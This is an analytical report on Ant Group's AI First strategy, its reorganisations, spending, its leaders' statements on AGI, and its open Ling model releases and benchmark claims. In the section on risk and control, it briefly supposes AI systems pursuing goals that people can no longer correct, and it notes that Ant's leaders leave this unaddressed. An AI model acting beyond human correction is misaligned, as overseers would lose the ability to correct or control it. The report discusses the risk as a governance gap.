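# Ant Group's "AI First" strategy and what its leaders have said about AGI

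## Where "AI First" came from and how Ant Group reorganised around it

Ant Group is a financial technology company in Hangzhou, China. It operates Alipay, which began as a payment tool and now also connects users to thousands of services from other companies. Ant Group says Alipay has more than one billion users. The company also runs credit, investment, insurance and health businesses. Alibaba, the e-commerce company that Ant grew out of, owns about a third of Ant.

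"AI First" is Ant's name for making artificial intelligence the top priority in its corporate strategy. Since 2025 the strategy has included research towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. This is an unusual aim for a company that earns its money from payments and loans.

Three people have led the strategy and explained it in public. Eric Jing (Jing Xiandong) has been chairman since 2018 and was chief executive from 2016 until the end of February 2025. Han Xinyi, whom English-language reports often call Cyril Han, has been chief executive since 1 March 2025. His background is in finance. According to *Ant President Cyril Han to Take CEO Role at Chinese Fintech Giant* (Chen, 2024), he worked at Alibaba for three years, helped it go public in New York, joined Ant in 2014 as an investment director and became chief financial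 officer in 2020. He Zhengyu is the chief technology officer and drives the AGI effort.

Ant's staff do not use a fixed definition of AGI. Richard Bian, who leads product and growth for the team behind Ant's Ling models, told Interconnects (2025), a publication on AI research, that he did not think there was a definitive answer to what AGI is. Ant releases Ling models with open weights, so anyone can download the trained parameters and run them, but the training data and code need not be included. Open-source developers object that this is not open source in their sense, and Bian accepted that objection.

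The Ling models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which a network contains many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a routing step activates only a few of them for each token (a word or part of a word). The model can therefore have a very large number of parameters but use only a small share of them at a time, which lowers the cost. An AI agent uses tools to carry out a task in several steps, such as booking a service and paying for it, instead of only answering questions. "Agentic commerce", a phrase that dominates Ant's 2026 letters, means buying and selling through such agents.

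### A strategy from 2023

Ant Group put forward its AI First strategy in 2023, about two years before Han Xinyi took over and Ant's large models began to appear in 2025. Chai, in *The new leader of Ant Group has fired the first shot*, wrote in December 2024 that Ant had set three strategic directions the year before, with AI First at the top, after completing its regulatory rectification. 环球网, in *蚂蚁集团亮相WAIC2025* (2025), also dates the strategy to 2023.

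The regulatory crackdown on Ant partly explains the timing of AI First. Chinese authorities halted Ant's stock market flotation in November 2020 and ordered an overhaul of its business model. The crackdown ended in July 2023 with a fine of 7.1 billion yuan, about 1 billion US dollars. In *Jack Ma pushes AI drive in rare speech since Ant crackdown*, Chen (2024) reported for Bloomberg that Ant had since been counting on technology and AI to restore its lost profit growth. AI First was therefore a plan for commercial recovery well before anyone at Ant seriously connected it to AGI.

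Both sources for 2023 are later press accounts. The evidence is firmer for early 2024, when Eric Jing listed Ant's key strategies in a staff memo as "AI First", "Alipay Double Flywheel" and "Accelerated Globalization". Moomoo's *Ant Group Implements New Organizational Changes* summarises the memo. The Double Flywheel meant running two businesses side by side, digital payments and the digital connection of merchants with users. Accelerated Globalization meant expanding abroad, chiefly through the subsidiary Ant International. In the same memo, Jing made Han Xinyi president, in charge of payments, digital connection and digital finance, and gave Ant International, the database company OceanBase and the business-technology unit Ant Digital their own boards.

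In this early form AI First was mostly about applications. Chai's examples from 2024 were two assistants, Zhixiaobao and Zhixiaozhu, which carry out tasks on users' instructions. By July 2025 Ant's description of the strategy still covered AI for health, finance and daily life, but also included exploring the upper limit of intelligence through AGI and robotics, according to 环球网. That year Ant added a dedicated AGI initiative with its own staff, started a recruitment scheme for AI research, and sharply increased spending.

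### December 2024 to April 2025

On 8 December 2024, Ant's twentieth anniversary, Eric Jing announced that Han Xinyi would become chief executive on 1 March 2025, taking charge of all businesses and daily management and reporting to Jing and the board. *螞蟻集團突然宣佈,明年3月換CEO!* (格隆匯, 2024) prints Jing's letter in full. The letter is about succession and the rise of younger managers, with no mention of AI. Jack Ma, Ant's co-founder, did talk about AI that day, telling staff in a speech that it would bring changes far beyond imagination over the next twenty years.

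On 23 December, while still president, Han Xinyi wrote to all staff and split the Alipay business in two. A Digital Payment Business Group took online payments, offline payments and the company Alipay (China). A new Alipay Business Group took the app, advertising and the divisions that bring in merchants, from travel to logistics. Each group received a management committee and a president. The presidency was to rotate every six months, with the first terms ending on 30 June 2025. The rotating president was responsible for carrying out Ant's strategy within the group, but the divisions' general managers still reported to Han. He therefore tested possible successors without putting a full layer of management between himself and the divisions.

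Han Xinyi named both the Double Flywheel and AI First in the opening lines of the letter, but he divided the business according to the flywheel, with payments on one side and users and merchants on the other. The AI part of the reshuffle was more modest. Chai reported that Ant merged its departments for AI platforms, AI infrastructure and AI product operations with its data platform department. Ant also swapped the chief technology officers of several business groups, though this may have had little to do with AI. Chai connects the move to a system fault that had disrupted customers' refunds during the Singles' Day shopping festival.

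The AGI effort began two months later, after DeepSeek, a Chinese AI laboratory, drew worldwide attention with its open reasoning model R1. Bian told Interconnects that DeepSeek's work had shown AGI research was probably not only for the richest players, and that Ant decided it wanted to be more like DeepSeek. In February 2025 Ant started InclusionAI, the initiative under which it now publishes its open models and software.

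Bian described InclusionAI as an initiative "directly driven by our CTO" rather than an organisation. Ant took people from the teams that built financial models, its existing research institute and user experience, and brought them together, in part physically, to work only on InclusionAI. Bian admitted that some people in the company were sceptical at first. He justified the initiative by arguing that Ant's businesses in finance, insurance, medicine and technical services would depend on the fundamentals of AI over the next five to ten years, and that the company must not give up on language models.

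Bian's account is good evidence of how the team came together but weaker evidence of why the leadership approved it, since he called the decision "beyond my pay grade" and his job includes promoting the models. InclusionAI started in the last month of Eric Jing's term as chief executive, so the turn to AGI was not simply the first act of his successor, Han Xinyi, although Han was already president and was known to be taking over.

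In April 2025 Ant announced Plan A, a recruitment scheme for AI researchers within its year-round campus programme, Ant Star. It was open to outstanding graduates in science, engineering and mathematics from universities worldwide. Ant promised them "unrestricted access to AI hardware", tailored career paths, considerable research freedom, and senior researchers as personal mentors, but did not say how many places there were. In the announcement, He Zhengyu committed the company to investing in AGI. Ant seems to have been competing on working conditions, especially computing power, for people whom a specialised laboratory might otherwise hire. *蚂蚁集团披露AI普惠进展* (李, 2025) dates the scheme's formal launch to 2024, but Ant's own release presents it as new in April 2025, which is the safer date.

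### Health, incentives and the merger of 2026

The next change came on 7 November 2025, when Han Xinyi raised Ant's healthcare division to a Health Business Group, giving it the same rank as Alipay, Digital Payment, Credit, and the group for wealth management and insurance. Its president, Zhang Junjie, had joined Ant in 2014 as one of the earliest members of Alipay's medical team and now reported directly to Han, according to Caixin Global's *Ant Group Elevates Health Care to Core Business in Major AI Push* (2025). Han justified the promotion by pointing to what AI could do for healthcare. Of Ant's reorganisations up to then, this one most clearly tied a change in rank to AI. It promoted a business rather than a laboratory, and the group's main product is an AI application, the health assistant AQ (Afu in Chinese).

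In early February 2026 Han Xinyi wrote to staff again. He introduced an incentive plan called AI Credit, promised more work on both AGI and applications, and warned against settling for small victories, according to DoNews' *蚂蚁集团* news page. He also wanted Ant to make its business and its organisation AI-driven throughout. This soon affected staff whose jobs had nothing to do with training models. Alipay dissolved its user-interface technology department and moved the staff into the business lines, where "front-end engineers" became "full-stack engineers for agent development". The group around Ant's online bank turned software testers into developers. *吴敏芝出任新支付宝事业群总裁兼任蚂蚁CPO，蚂蚁加速押注智能体商业* (郑, 2026) describes these moves as the end of an arrangement from the mobile internet era, in which central technical departments served many businesses. The new job titles don't prove that the work changed,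 though the staff of Alipay's dissolved department now answer to different managers.

On 21 September 2026 Han Xinyi reversed his own split by merging the Alipay group, the Digital Payment group and Zhima Credit, Ant's credit-scoring unit, into a single Alipay Business Group under Wu Minzhi. Wu had spent more than twenty years at Alibaba, where she ran the international trade and business-to-business groups, and had led a reform of Ant's job grades. She kept her post as chief people officer. 金融界 reported in *蚂蚁集团合并支付宝、数字支付及芝麻信用三大业务，组建新支付宝事业群，吴敏芝任总裁兼CPO* (2026) that the functions for strategic operations and business development now report to her too, and that the number of top-level business groups fell from five to four. She replaces the rotating presidents of 2024 as sole president, with authority over both the business and its staff.

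Ant and the trade press explain the merger differently. In his letter, Han Xinyi wrote that agentic commerce was about to grow at scale and that the Double Flywheel had been preparation for this. 金融科技日报, in *蚂蚁大调整 迟到两年的纠错* (2026), calls the merger a belated correction of a mistake. As an example of the mistake, it describes a user asking Alipay's assistant to book and pay for a car wash. The old Alipay group had to interpret the request and call the merchant's service, the Digital Payment group had to make the payment, and Zhima Credit had to check the authorisation, the risk and whether the merchant delivered. The three units therefore had to agree on schedules and technical interfaces for a single purchase.

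The second explanation fits the facts better. If Ant had split payments from the app to prepare for agents, it would hardly have needed to rejoin them 21 months later. Han Xinyi had also said at a conference in Shanghai earlier that month that agentic commerce was arriving much more slowly than expected. *支付宝宣布组织调整和全新任命，瞄准智能体商业爆发前夜* (陈, 2026) reports Han's view that the industry's forecasts of the previous year had been too optimistic. Users lacked good services to try, and merchants would not build them without users. Merging three units removes some internal friction, and Wu Minzhi's experience with merchants may help recruit more of them, but neither gives shoppers a reason to let an agent buy for them.

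The changes to Ant's AI teams that the Chinese press reported in the second half of 2026 concerned applications, not the people who train the Ling models. In July, 象先志 (2026) wrote in *灵光一号位转岗，蚂蚁阿福收兵* that the head of Lingguang, Ant's general-purpose assistant, was moving to the health app Afu and that some of his staff would also support it. 象先志 interprets this as a retreat from the contest among general assistants, in which Lingguang had not reached the top ten by monthly users. On 4 August, 鞭牛士 (2026) relayed a report in *蚂蚁阿福1号位伟鹤将离职，寒洛接任* that Afu's head, Zhang Junjie, was about to leave and that the former head of Lingguang had taken his place. Afu called the story false that afternoon, according to a Yicai headline. The report of staff moving from Lingguang is therefore better supported than the report of Zhang's departure.

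### What the spending figures cover

Ant spent 23.45 billion yuan on research and development in 2024, according to 李, who cites the company's sustainability report. That was more than a tenth of its revenue for the third year running. 郑 reports that technology spending rose 49.38% in 2025 to 35.03 billion yuan (roughly 5 billion US dollars), a record both in amount and as a share of revenue. Although the two articles label the spending differently, the growth rate matches their totals, so the figures evidently belong to the same series.

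The large increase of 11.6 billion yuan came in the year Ant started InclusionAI, but it did not necessarily go to AGI, or even to AI. Ant's account of its research for 2024 includes blockchain, distributed databases and privacy-preserving computation as well as AI models and robotics. Ant Group (2026) lists foundational models, AI for payments and everyday services, and AI for health as major areas of research spending, but gives no figure for each. These areas could include both models that plan payments and models that extend general reasoning, and the split between them can't be worked out from the total.

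Profit figures do not settle the matter either. Bloomberg, in *Jack Ma-Backed Ant's Profit Fell 91% on AI Spending, Fair Value* (2026), estimated from Alibaba's accounts that Ant's quarterly profit had dropped to about 1.2 billion yuan. The drop came partly from heavier spending on AI and health care, and partly from a fall in the value of some of Ant's investments, which is unrelated to research.

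## What Han Xinyi, Eric Jing and He Zhengyu have said about AGI

Ant gives no separate figure for its spending on AGI, so the best guide to what the company means by the goal is what its leaders have said. Almost all of Ant's talk of AGI comes from He Zhengyu and the staff around him, though people often credit Han Xinyi and Eric Jing as well. Of the three, only He Zhengyu talks about it regularly. Searches in Chinese and English found no speech or interview in which Han or Jing uses the term AGI or its Chinese equivalent, 通用人工智能, though the search of news about Jing was less complete. Han's letter to staff of February 2026 included a promise about AGI, but DoNews only summarised that promise, so it is unclear whether Han used the term himself.

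### He Zhengyu on general-purpose AI

He Zhengyu, who became chief technology officer in 2023, was cautious at first. In a speech at the Fortune Innovation Forum in Hong Kong on 27 March 2024, he called the journey towards AGI "a marathon, not a 100-meter dash" (PG, 2024, *Breaking the AI Accessibility Barrier*). In PG's paraphrase, he compared AI to a teenager who can do remarkable things but still relies on existing knowledge. He expected AI to produce new knowledge on its own before the first AGI arrived, which is the closest any Ant leader has come to naming a test for progress towards AGI.

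He was more optimistic a year later, in April 2025, when Ant Group quoted him in the press release for the Plan A recruitment scheme. He told prospective applicants that AI was "finally on the verge of becoming general-purpose" and could meet "long-tail demands" at "nearly no marginal cost".

Long-tail demands are needs that few people share, and marginal cost is the cost of serving one more customer. Suppose a company spends F to build a service for one need, and then c each time someone uses it. If n people each use it once and pay p, the company makes money only when n(p − c) > F. For a rare need, n is small, so companies usually don't serve it. With a general model, the company pays for training once and spreads the cost over every need the model can meet. F for each further need then falls towards zero, so rare needs become worth serving.

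The argument fails wherever F stays high, as in medicine or law, where someone still has to collect expert data and check the answers. He Zhengyu described part of this problem at a developer conference of OceanBase, Ant's database company. According to AntTech's *How Massive Data Shapes the AGI Era*, a company summary, he said that cheap public data was running out, that valuable data in law and healthcare was hard to obtain, and that a lack of good test data made checking a model like alchemy.

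The best-known phrase comes from the October 2025 press release for Ling-1T, a language model with a trillion parameters. In it, Ant Group quoted He Zhengyu as saying that AGI "should be a public good" and a shared milestone for humanity. This is a moral claim about who ought to have AGI, and it does not follow from the economic argument, because a company can serve rare needs cheaply while keeping its model private and charging for every use.

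In economics, a public good, such as street lighting, is something that nobody can stop others from using and that one person can use without leaving less for the rest. In his next sentence, He Zhengyu said Ant wanted to build "practical, inclusive AGI services that benefit everyone". That is a lower standard, because a company can sell inclusive services at a profit. He had already said in Hong Kong in 2024 that AI should be for everyone, and by October 2025 he had strengthened that message and applied it to AGI.

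Richard Bian of InclusionAI used much the same words in his interview with Interconnects, calling AGI a shared milestone for humanity, "not a privileged asset". "Shared milestone" therefore looks like a standard company phrase, although He Zhengyu, who runs the effort, may have coined it.

Bian said that the usual one-line definitions of AGI meant nothing to him personally. He compared today's AI laboratories to the ships that left Lisbon in the 1400s, some of which sailed west for India and came upon America. The laboratories agreed on a few directions, such as mixture-of-experts designs and reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results), but did not know where these would lead. He mentioned theories that machine intelligence might at some point exceed human intelligence, and said that Ant was looking towards that point. His answer is candid, but it leaves Ant with a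 goal that has no test for success, so nobody can show that the company has missed it.

Ant's sales staff use the term even more loosely. In March 2026 Ant Digital Technologies (2026) presented an "Enterprise AGI strategy" at a summit for chief information officers. It was a range of products, from foundation models to applications for particular industries, none of which requires AGI.

### Han Xinyi on applications and specialist knowledge

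Han Xinyi has mostly talked about what AI can do for Ant's customers. At an industry conference in Shanghai in July 2025, he said that AI still faced multiple challenges and that combining it with other technologies would raise its lower limit, according to gmt8press' *Ant Group CEO Han Xinyi* (2025). The technologies Ant was working on included identity verification and security. "Lower limit" presumably means how well an AI service performs at its worst, which matters when the service handles money or health. By contrast, when Ant described AI First that month, it said the purpose of AGI was to explore the upper limit of intelligence.

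His boldest remarks came on 11 September 2025 at the Inclusion Conference on the Bund, an annual technology conference in Shanghai. On a panel with Zhang Lei of Xiaomi and the investor Zhu Xiaohu, he said that large models might eventually "consume" all software and that AI agents could make apps unnecessary. TMTPost's *AI Agents Could Replace Apps Entirely, Says Ant Group CEO* (2025) reports his reasoning that software solves well-defined problems by fixed methods, and large models can now do the same more flexibly. Zhang and Zhu disagreed, and according to Wallstreetcn's *Zhu Xiaohu* (2025), both expected AI and software to coexist. Zhu argued that a model that makes things up even 1% of the time cannot replace software for managing complex processes.

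Han was much more careful about health. In TMTPost's paraphrase, he thought general-purpose models unlikely to replace specialist ones in the short term. He expected it to be "a very long time" before AI could replace doctors, so his longer forecast was about doctors and not about specialist models. Wallstreetcn reports his reasons in more detail:

- Training needs data at the level of chief physicians, and a single data point can cost hundreds of dollars or more.
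- Developers must suppress hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact, without making the model less capable.
- Medical ethics needs the guidance of leading doctors.
- Some treatment requires physical contact.

These are serious reasons, but Han also had a commercial interest in general models falling short. Ant had launched its own health assistant three months earlier, and he described professional ability in medicine as a moat against competitors.

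On 8 November 2025, the day after he made health a separate business group, Han told a forum of internet entrepreneurs in Wuzhen that "AI's core value lies in applications" (quoted in Chinese by 李). Luo Ji, who heads Ant's platform technology group, spoke that day at a forum on frontier models at the same conference. According to the company summary in AntTech's *Ant Group's AntBaiLing Model* (2025), Luo presented Ant's trillion-parameter models as advancing both AGI research and inclusive applications.

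By July 2026 Han had extended his doubts about general models from medicine to business. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, he said that models trained on public knowledge may not really understand how a company works. He said a company's AI should learn inside the company's real processes and from its data, until it develops judgement that suits that company. 紫牛新闻's *聚焦WAIC｜蚂蚁韩歆毅：企业需要聪明的智能体，更需要可信的智能体* (2026) reports that he called this "Experience AI".

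Han drew on Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who had spoken at the same conference. Sutton argues that models trained on fixed human data are approaching a ceiling, and that real intelligence must come from an agent's own interaction with its surroundings. Han's point was narrower, since much of the experience he wanted agents to use was private knowledge that a company's staff had already accumulated, which is also human data. Sutton's argument also supports agents that can learn in any setting, which might need little from any one company. Han's version suited Ant Digital, which launched a product for building company agents during the conference.

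Han has made a dated forecast about agentic commerce, but none about AGI. On 17 August 2026 he told Alipay's AI conference for partners that agentic commerce would take off within 6 to 12 months, according to 财经网's *蚂蚁集团 CEO 韩歆毅：智能体商业将在6至12个月内爆发* (2026). 新浪网's *蚂蚁集团CEO韩歆毅：智能体商业的ChatGPT时刻已经到来* (2026) reports that on 11 September he told the Bund conference that agentic commerce had already reached its "ChatGPT moment", because agents were moving from demonstrations into real transactions. He also admitted that month that growth had been slower than the industry expected. His claim about a "ChatGPT moment" is hard to verify, but the August forecast can be checked by August 2027.

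### Eric Jing on inclusion

Eric Jing has talked about AI chiefly as a way to help small businesses. On 14 November 2025 he joined a panel at the Singapore FinTech Festival with Agustín Carstens, former general manager of the Bank for International Settlements, and Ravi Menon, former head of Singapore's central bank. "Agentic AI will act like your COO, your CFO", he said. He argued that many small firms lack the staff and digital skills to trade abroad, and that agents could do some of the planning and paperwork. Ant Group (2025) published these remarks in its own account of the panel. finews.asia's *Ant Group Advances AI-Finance Vision From Singapore* repeats most of them and adds little independent confirmation.

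Jing came closest to discussing AGI in a keynote on digital finance. Peking University BiMBA's *Digital Finance in Practice & Future Outlook* (2026) paraphrased the speech on 4 February 2026. He may have given it earlier, perhaps at a symposium on 22 November 2025 that BiMBA's *Digital Financial Innovation in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes.

Jing divided the development of agentic commerce into four stages. In the first, AI makes recommendations and the user decides. In the second, AI acts alone within limits the user has authorised, and in the third, several agents work together on a task. In the fourth, "Human-Machine Symbiosis", agents stop being external tools and become "living entities" in the physical and digital worlds. The first three stages describe how much people let agents do, and none of them needs AGI. The fourth sounds like a prediction of a new kind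 of being, though its wording comes from an English paraphrase. Jing concluded that agents trading with each other might settle their accounts through blockchain, smart contracts or China's digital currency.

In a joint address for Ant's 2025 sustainability report, Jing and Han also asked whether technological progress necessarily leads to shared prosperity. They wrote that the answer lies "not in the technology itself, but in the people who use ..." (quoted in Lagonsin, 2026, *Ant Group posts record USD $5.17 billion R&D spend*). They put the responsibility on the users of AI, whereas He Zhengyu's claim about a public good concerns who should have access to AI.

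Geopolitechs' *What is AGI* contrasts the intense American debate about AGI with more cautious official statements from China. That caution may explain some of Han's and Jing's silence, but Chinese executives can speak freely about AGI. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, said that AGI was a certainty and only the beginning, and that the final goal was an AI that surpasses people in every respect (gmt8press, *Ali Wu Yongming*, 2025). The difference between Han and Jing and their colleague He Zhengyu probably has more to do with their roles. Han and Jing need to persuade merchants, patients and regulators, while He also has to recruit researchers and win over developers.

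### Whether their views of general models fit together

He Zhengyu and Han Xinyi seem to contradict each other. If AI is about to become general-purpose and can serve rare needs at almost no extra cost, a specialist health model should have no lasting advantage, and a company should not need to train agents on its own experience.

Their views of the technology are compatible, though, because Ant can train a general model first and specialise it afterwards. Bian compared the Ling models to the kernel of an operating system, the core on which everything else runs, and described reinforcement learning as a way to make an intelligent but unpolished individual much better in one field. He Zhengyu's keynote for OceanBase also supports this view, because a shortage of medical data would matter only if models needed that data. Han limited his claim about specialist models to the short term.

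The economics fit He Zhengyu's argument less well. If a new field requires data at hundreds of dollars a point and senior physicians to supply it, entering that field is expensive, and his argument works only within fields Ant has already paid to enter. Once Ant has a good medical model, answering a question about a rare disease may cost little more than answering one about a common cold, but that doesn't make it cheap to enter another profession. Han's priorities are consistent with this. In Wuzhen he named daily services, health and finance as Ant's three fields.

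Han Xinyi's and He Zhengyu's views would conflict if general models matched specialist ones in medicine without the expensive data. He Zhengyu would then have been right to be optimistic, and the competitive advantage Han describes would be gone.

### Jobs

He Zhengyu spoke about employment to about 300 people at a Singapore National Employers Federation summit. According to The Straits Times' *AI isn't the rival, the person who masters it is* (2025), he warned people not to see AI as an opponent, because they will lose to those who master it. He compared the situation to the early days of Google search, when people who refused to use it fell behind and caught up later. The newspaper also reported that he wants his team to "focus 200 per cent on AI", especially AGI. The article's definition of AGI is the newspaper's own.

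His advice makes job loss a matter of individual effort. It does not cover the case in which everyone learns to use AI and the work still needs fewer people. Zhu Xiaohu had described that case two months earlier on the panel with Han, saying that projects that once took hundreds of people might now need only ten.

Han said in July 2026 that AI would replace only standard, repetitive work, not human judgement or creativity. On 9 September 2026, he spoke about AI and economic growth at the Bund conference. 财经网's *蚂蚁集团CEO韩歆毅：AI经济不能只靠资本投入，要创造新供给、激活新需求* (2026) reports that he called for a fairer division of the gains between capital and labour, more training, better redistribution, and social protection for workers during the transition.

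Han also responded to a proposal for "human-reserved posts", jobs that only people may hold. He found this reasonable for work that carries ethical responsibility, such as judging court cases, but thought that using administrative orders to protect existing jobs more generally could reduce productivity. According to 紫牛新闻's report of the speech, he also warned that if companies use AI only to cut costs and replace workers, without creating new demand, supply and demand could become unbalanced.

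Han went well beyond He Zhengyu's advice by accepting that workers will need more than new skills, but most of his remedies are for governments to carry out. Han promised more AI innovation from Ant in its three fields and open, trustworthy infrastructure for agentic commerce. He made no promise about jobs at Ant or about sharing its profits from AI.

### Risk and control

Han made his strongest statement about rules, that compliance is the lifeblood of innovation, in a speech about digital tokens (Chen, 2025, *Ant's CEO Vows Chinese Fintech Giant Won't Issue Virtual Coins*). On AI, he has talked about hallucinations, data security, privacy and medical ethics. When he calls for trustworthy agents in companies, he means agents that work with authentic, traceable data, which Ant would protect with blockchain and encrypted computing. Jing told the Singapore panel that people should use the new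 technology while keeping its risks in mind, and he praised regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision. All of these measures guard against products that fail, leak data or break rules.

None of the three discusses loss of control in these statements, meaning an AI system pursuing goals that people can no longer correct, or how people might misuse powerful open models. Jing's second stage, in which an agent acts only within authorised limits, touches on control, and identity checks can help against fraud. Neither idea deals with the machines Bian imagines, which are more intelligent than people.

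Other people in Chinese AI have raised the subject in public. At the 2025 Bund conference, where Han spoke about software, the investor Zhang Hongjiang warned of dangers ranging from structural unemployment to existential crises, according to TMTPost. In July 2026 Tang Jie, founder of the model developer Zhipu AI, wrote to employees about a new plan for AGI research. TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026) lists "extreme safety governance" among the plan's four priorities. Tang also singled out mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model reaches its decisions internally. His letter only sets out a plan, but it makes safety part of the AGI research itself, which Ant's leaders have not done in their statements.

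He Zhengyu said in Hong Kong in 2024 that Ant tests all its AI products on its own security platform, Yitianjian, and puts them through an ethics review. In Wuzhen, Han listed advisory committees on technology ethics and medical ethics, and a joint programme on AI ethics. A frontier safety policy is more specific than these measures: a developer states which dangerous abilities it will test for in its most capable models and what it will do if it finds them. None of the three men mentions such a policy at Ant in these statements, or a safety commitment that Ant has signed with governments or other companies. Ant may still have one or both.

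## How the "public good" claim was carried into open model releases

Ant's best evidence that it means He Zhengyu's claim about AGI as a public good is the models it gives away. Between March 2025 and November 2026 it published the weights of more than twenty. Over the same period it largely stopped presenting new models as steps towards AGI, and began to present them as tools for office work and software agents. The main language models were:

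| Announced | Model | Parameters (total / active per token) | How Ant presented it |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Ling-Plus | 290 billion / 28.8 billion | Large models without premium chips |
| October 2025 | Ling-1T | 1 trillion / 50 billion | A step towards AGI for everyone |
| February 2026 | Ling-2.5-1T and Ring-2.5-1T | 1 trillion | Efficient reasoning, a further step towards AGI |
| April 2026 | Ling-2.6-1T | 1 trillion | Fewer tokens, reliable work for companies |
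| July 2026 | Ling-3.0-flash | 124 billion / 5.1 billion | Strong results from a small model |
| September 2026 | Ling-3.1-flash | 560 billion / 25 billion | Agents, search and office software |
| November 2026 | Ling-3.2-flash | 560 billion / 25 billion | Images, video and long agent tasks |
| November 2026 | Ling-3.2-air | 124 billion / 5.5 billion | Work done through tools |

### From AGI to office work

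Ant's claims for its open models were modest at first. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a paper by the company's Ling Team, presented Ling-Plus and the smaller Ling-Lite as a contribution to "the inclusive development of AI technologies". Its introduction mentioned AGI only as a topic that recent models had prompted people to discuss. inclusionAI was more ambitious on its page on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, where it described its projects as efforts towards AGI.

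The October 2025 announcement of Ling-1T linked the "public good" claim to Ant Group's open model releases. After the "public good" sentence, Ant Group quoted He Zhengyu as calling the release of Ling-1T and Ring-1T-preview "a key step" in the company's commitment to open and collaborative progress. In February 2026 Ant Group still described Ling-2.5-1T and Ring-2.5-1T as another step towards AGI, but only near the end of a text about context length, token use and work with agents. That text did not use the phrase "public good".

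By April, Ant had also stopped mentioning AGI, at least in CnTechPost's account, *Ant Group open-sources Ling-2.6-1T model*. Ant said it was not simply pursuing size or benchmark scores. It stressed stable execution of complex tasks and lower costs for companies, and hoped to speed up the commercialisation of agent workflows. Later launches had the same emphasis. According to TechNode's *Ant Group launches Ling-3.1-flash with 560 billion parameters* (2026), Ant intended that model for agents, search, office software and specialist applications. *蚂蚁百灵开源医疗健康模型LingSante-3.1-flash* (涂, 2026) reports that in November Ant also open-sourced a medical model, LingSante-3.1-flash, which its health app already uses.

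Ant's researchers have kept some of the larger ambition. In *Ring-Zero* (July 2026), they applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained trillion-parameter model, without first training it on worked examples of reasoning. They offered the method as an "open playbook" that would help others build "self-evolving systems". The change in the announcements is therefore weak evidence that Ant gave up on AGI. The announcements probably changed more because Ant was by 2026 trying to win companies that pay for models by the token and have little use for a promise about AGI.

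### How lower costs are supposed to include more people

Since the first paper, Ant has argued that cheaper AI is more inclusive. The Ling Team wrote in *Every FLOP Counts* that developers usually train mixture-of-experts models on high-end chips such as Nvidia's H100 and H800, and that the price of these chips kept the models out of reach for organisations with fewer resources. The team trained Ling-Plus on 9 trillion tokens across five hardware configurations. By its estimate, training on a trillion tokens cost about 6.35 million yuan on the high-end chips and 5.08 million yuan on a lower-specification system, a saving of 20%. Over all 9 trillion tokens, that would be about 46 million yuan instead of 57 million.

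Cheap chips do not by themselves make training cheap, as the paper's price list shows. The Ling Team identified its five chips only by letter. The fastest, D, has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second and costs 27.5 yuan an hour, or about 36 trillion operations per second for each yuan of hourly cost. Chip A, the easiest to obtain, gives about 53 trillion per yuan. The other three give between 26 and 31 trillion, which makes them worse value than D. The saving therefore depended on a good supply of chip A and on software that could move a training run between different types of chip. Even then, the team warned, small differences in precision between chips can add up over a long run and change the result.

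Luo Ji connected this work to AGI in his Wuzhen speech of November 2025. According to 勃 (2025), in *2025乌镇互联网峰会*, he argued that scarce and increasingly expensive computing power was a key obstacle to further progress towards AGI through larger models. Ant was responding by using parameters, data and computing more efficiently. It wanted to turn the gains into faster answers and broader knowledge, and so make AGI applications available to everyone.

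Luo also said that Ant had built a cluster of about ten thousand Chinese-made chips. He said that more than 98% of training work on it ran stably and that its performance could rival that of international clusters. According to Luo, the cluster supported Ant's own models and the main open ones, but the only full-scale use he named was training and running models for security and risk control. His remarks don't show that Ant trained Ling-1T or Ring-1T on Chinese chips.

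A model performs about two operations per active parameter for each token, so an answer costs roughly 2 × A × T × p, where A is the number of active parameters, T the number of tokens and p the price of one operation. Ant has worked on all three factors, and the savings multiply. The mixture-of-experts design lowers A, and cheaper chips lower p. As for T, Ant reported that Ling-2.5-1T needed about 5,890 tokens per problem on AIME 2026, an American school mathematics competition, to match thinking models that typically used 15,000 to 23,000. With the same A and p, that would cut the cost of an answer by 61% to 74%.

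Ant's argument is weakest where it moves from lower costs to inclusion. Lower costs allow Ant to charge less or serve people who could not pay before, but Ant could also keep the savings. In October 2025 it presented efficiency as a way to bring AGI to everyone, and six months later it promoted much the same efficiency as a way for companies to cut their bills.

Ant has also promoted measures that favor small models. For Ling-3.0-flash it introduced "intelligence density", the average benchmark score divided by the total number of parameters in billions. 王 (2026), in *黄仁勋力挺开源同一天，蚂蚁百灵扔出124B“执行模型*, gives its value as 0.5. A model with 7.9 billion parameters would need an average score of only about 4 out of 100 to match that. The same article reports a more direct and more impressive comparison, in which Ling-3.0-flash beat Ring-2.6-1T, a trillion-parameter model that Ant had released openly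 in May, on 11 of 12 tests with about an eighth of the parameters.

### Scores and "world's first" claims

Ling-1T scored 70.42% on AIME 2025 and used a little over 4,000 tokens per problem. *Ant Group Unveils World's Latest Trillion-Parameter Open-Source Language Model* (zhangxinyue, 2025) compared this with 70.10% and more than 5,000 tokens for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. AIME 2025 had 30 problems, so the difference in accuracy is less than a tenth of one problem. Ant also said its results held "within constrained output token limits", which favour a model built to answer briefly over one built to reason at length.

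Luo said Ring-1T reached silver-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In February 2026 Ant reported that Ring-2.5-1T scored 35 out of 42 on the 2025 Olympiad, a gold-medal score, and 105 out of 126 on the Chinese equivalent. The Olympiad problems had been public for about seven months by then, so this was a less demanding test than attempting them when they were new.

Ant called Ring-1T-preview, released on 30 September 2025, the world's first open-source thinking model with a trillion parameters. That seems right if "open-source" means open weights, the term Ant's researchers used in *Every Step Evolves* (2025). Moonshot AI, a Chinese competitor, had released the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 in July 2025, but that model did not reason at length before answering, and the thinking version followed in November.

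Ant wrongly called Ring-2.5-1T "the world's first hybrid linear-architecture thinking model". MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had released one, MiniMax-M1, in June 2025. Hybrid models combine ordinary and linear attention. Ordinary attention compares each new token with all earlier ones, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention keeps a running summary of fixed size, so the work grows only in proportion to the length. MiniMax-M1 used seven linear layers for every ordinary one, according to a survey, *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026). Ant's claim could hold if limited to models with a trillion parameters, but the announcement doesn't include that condition.

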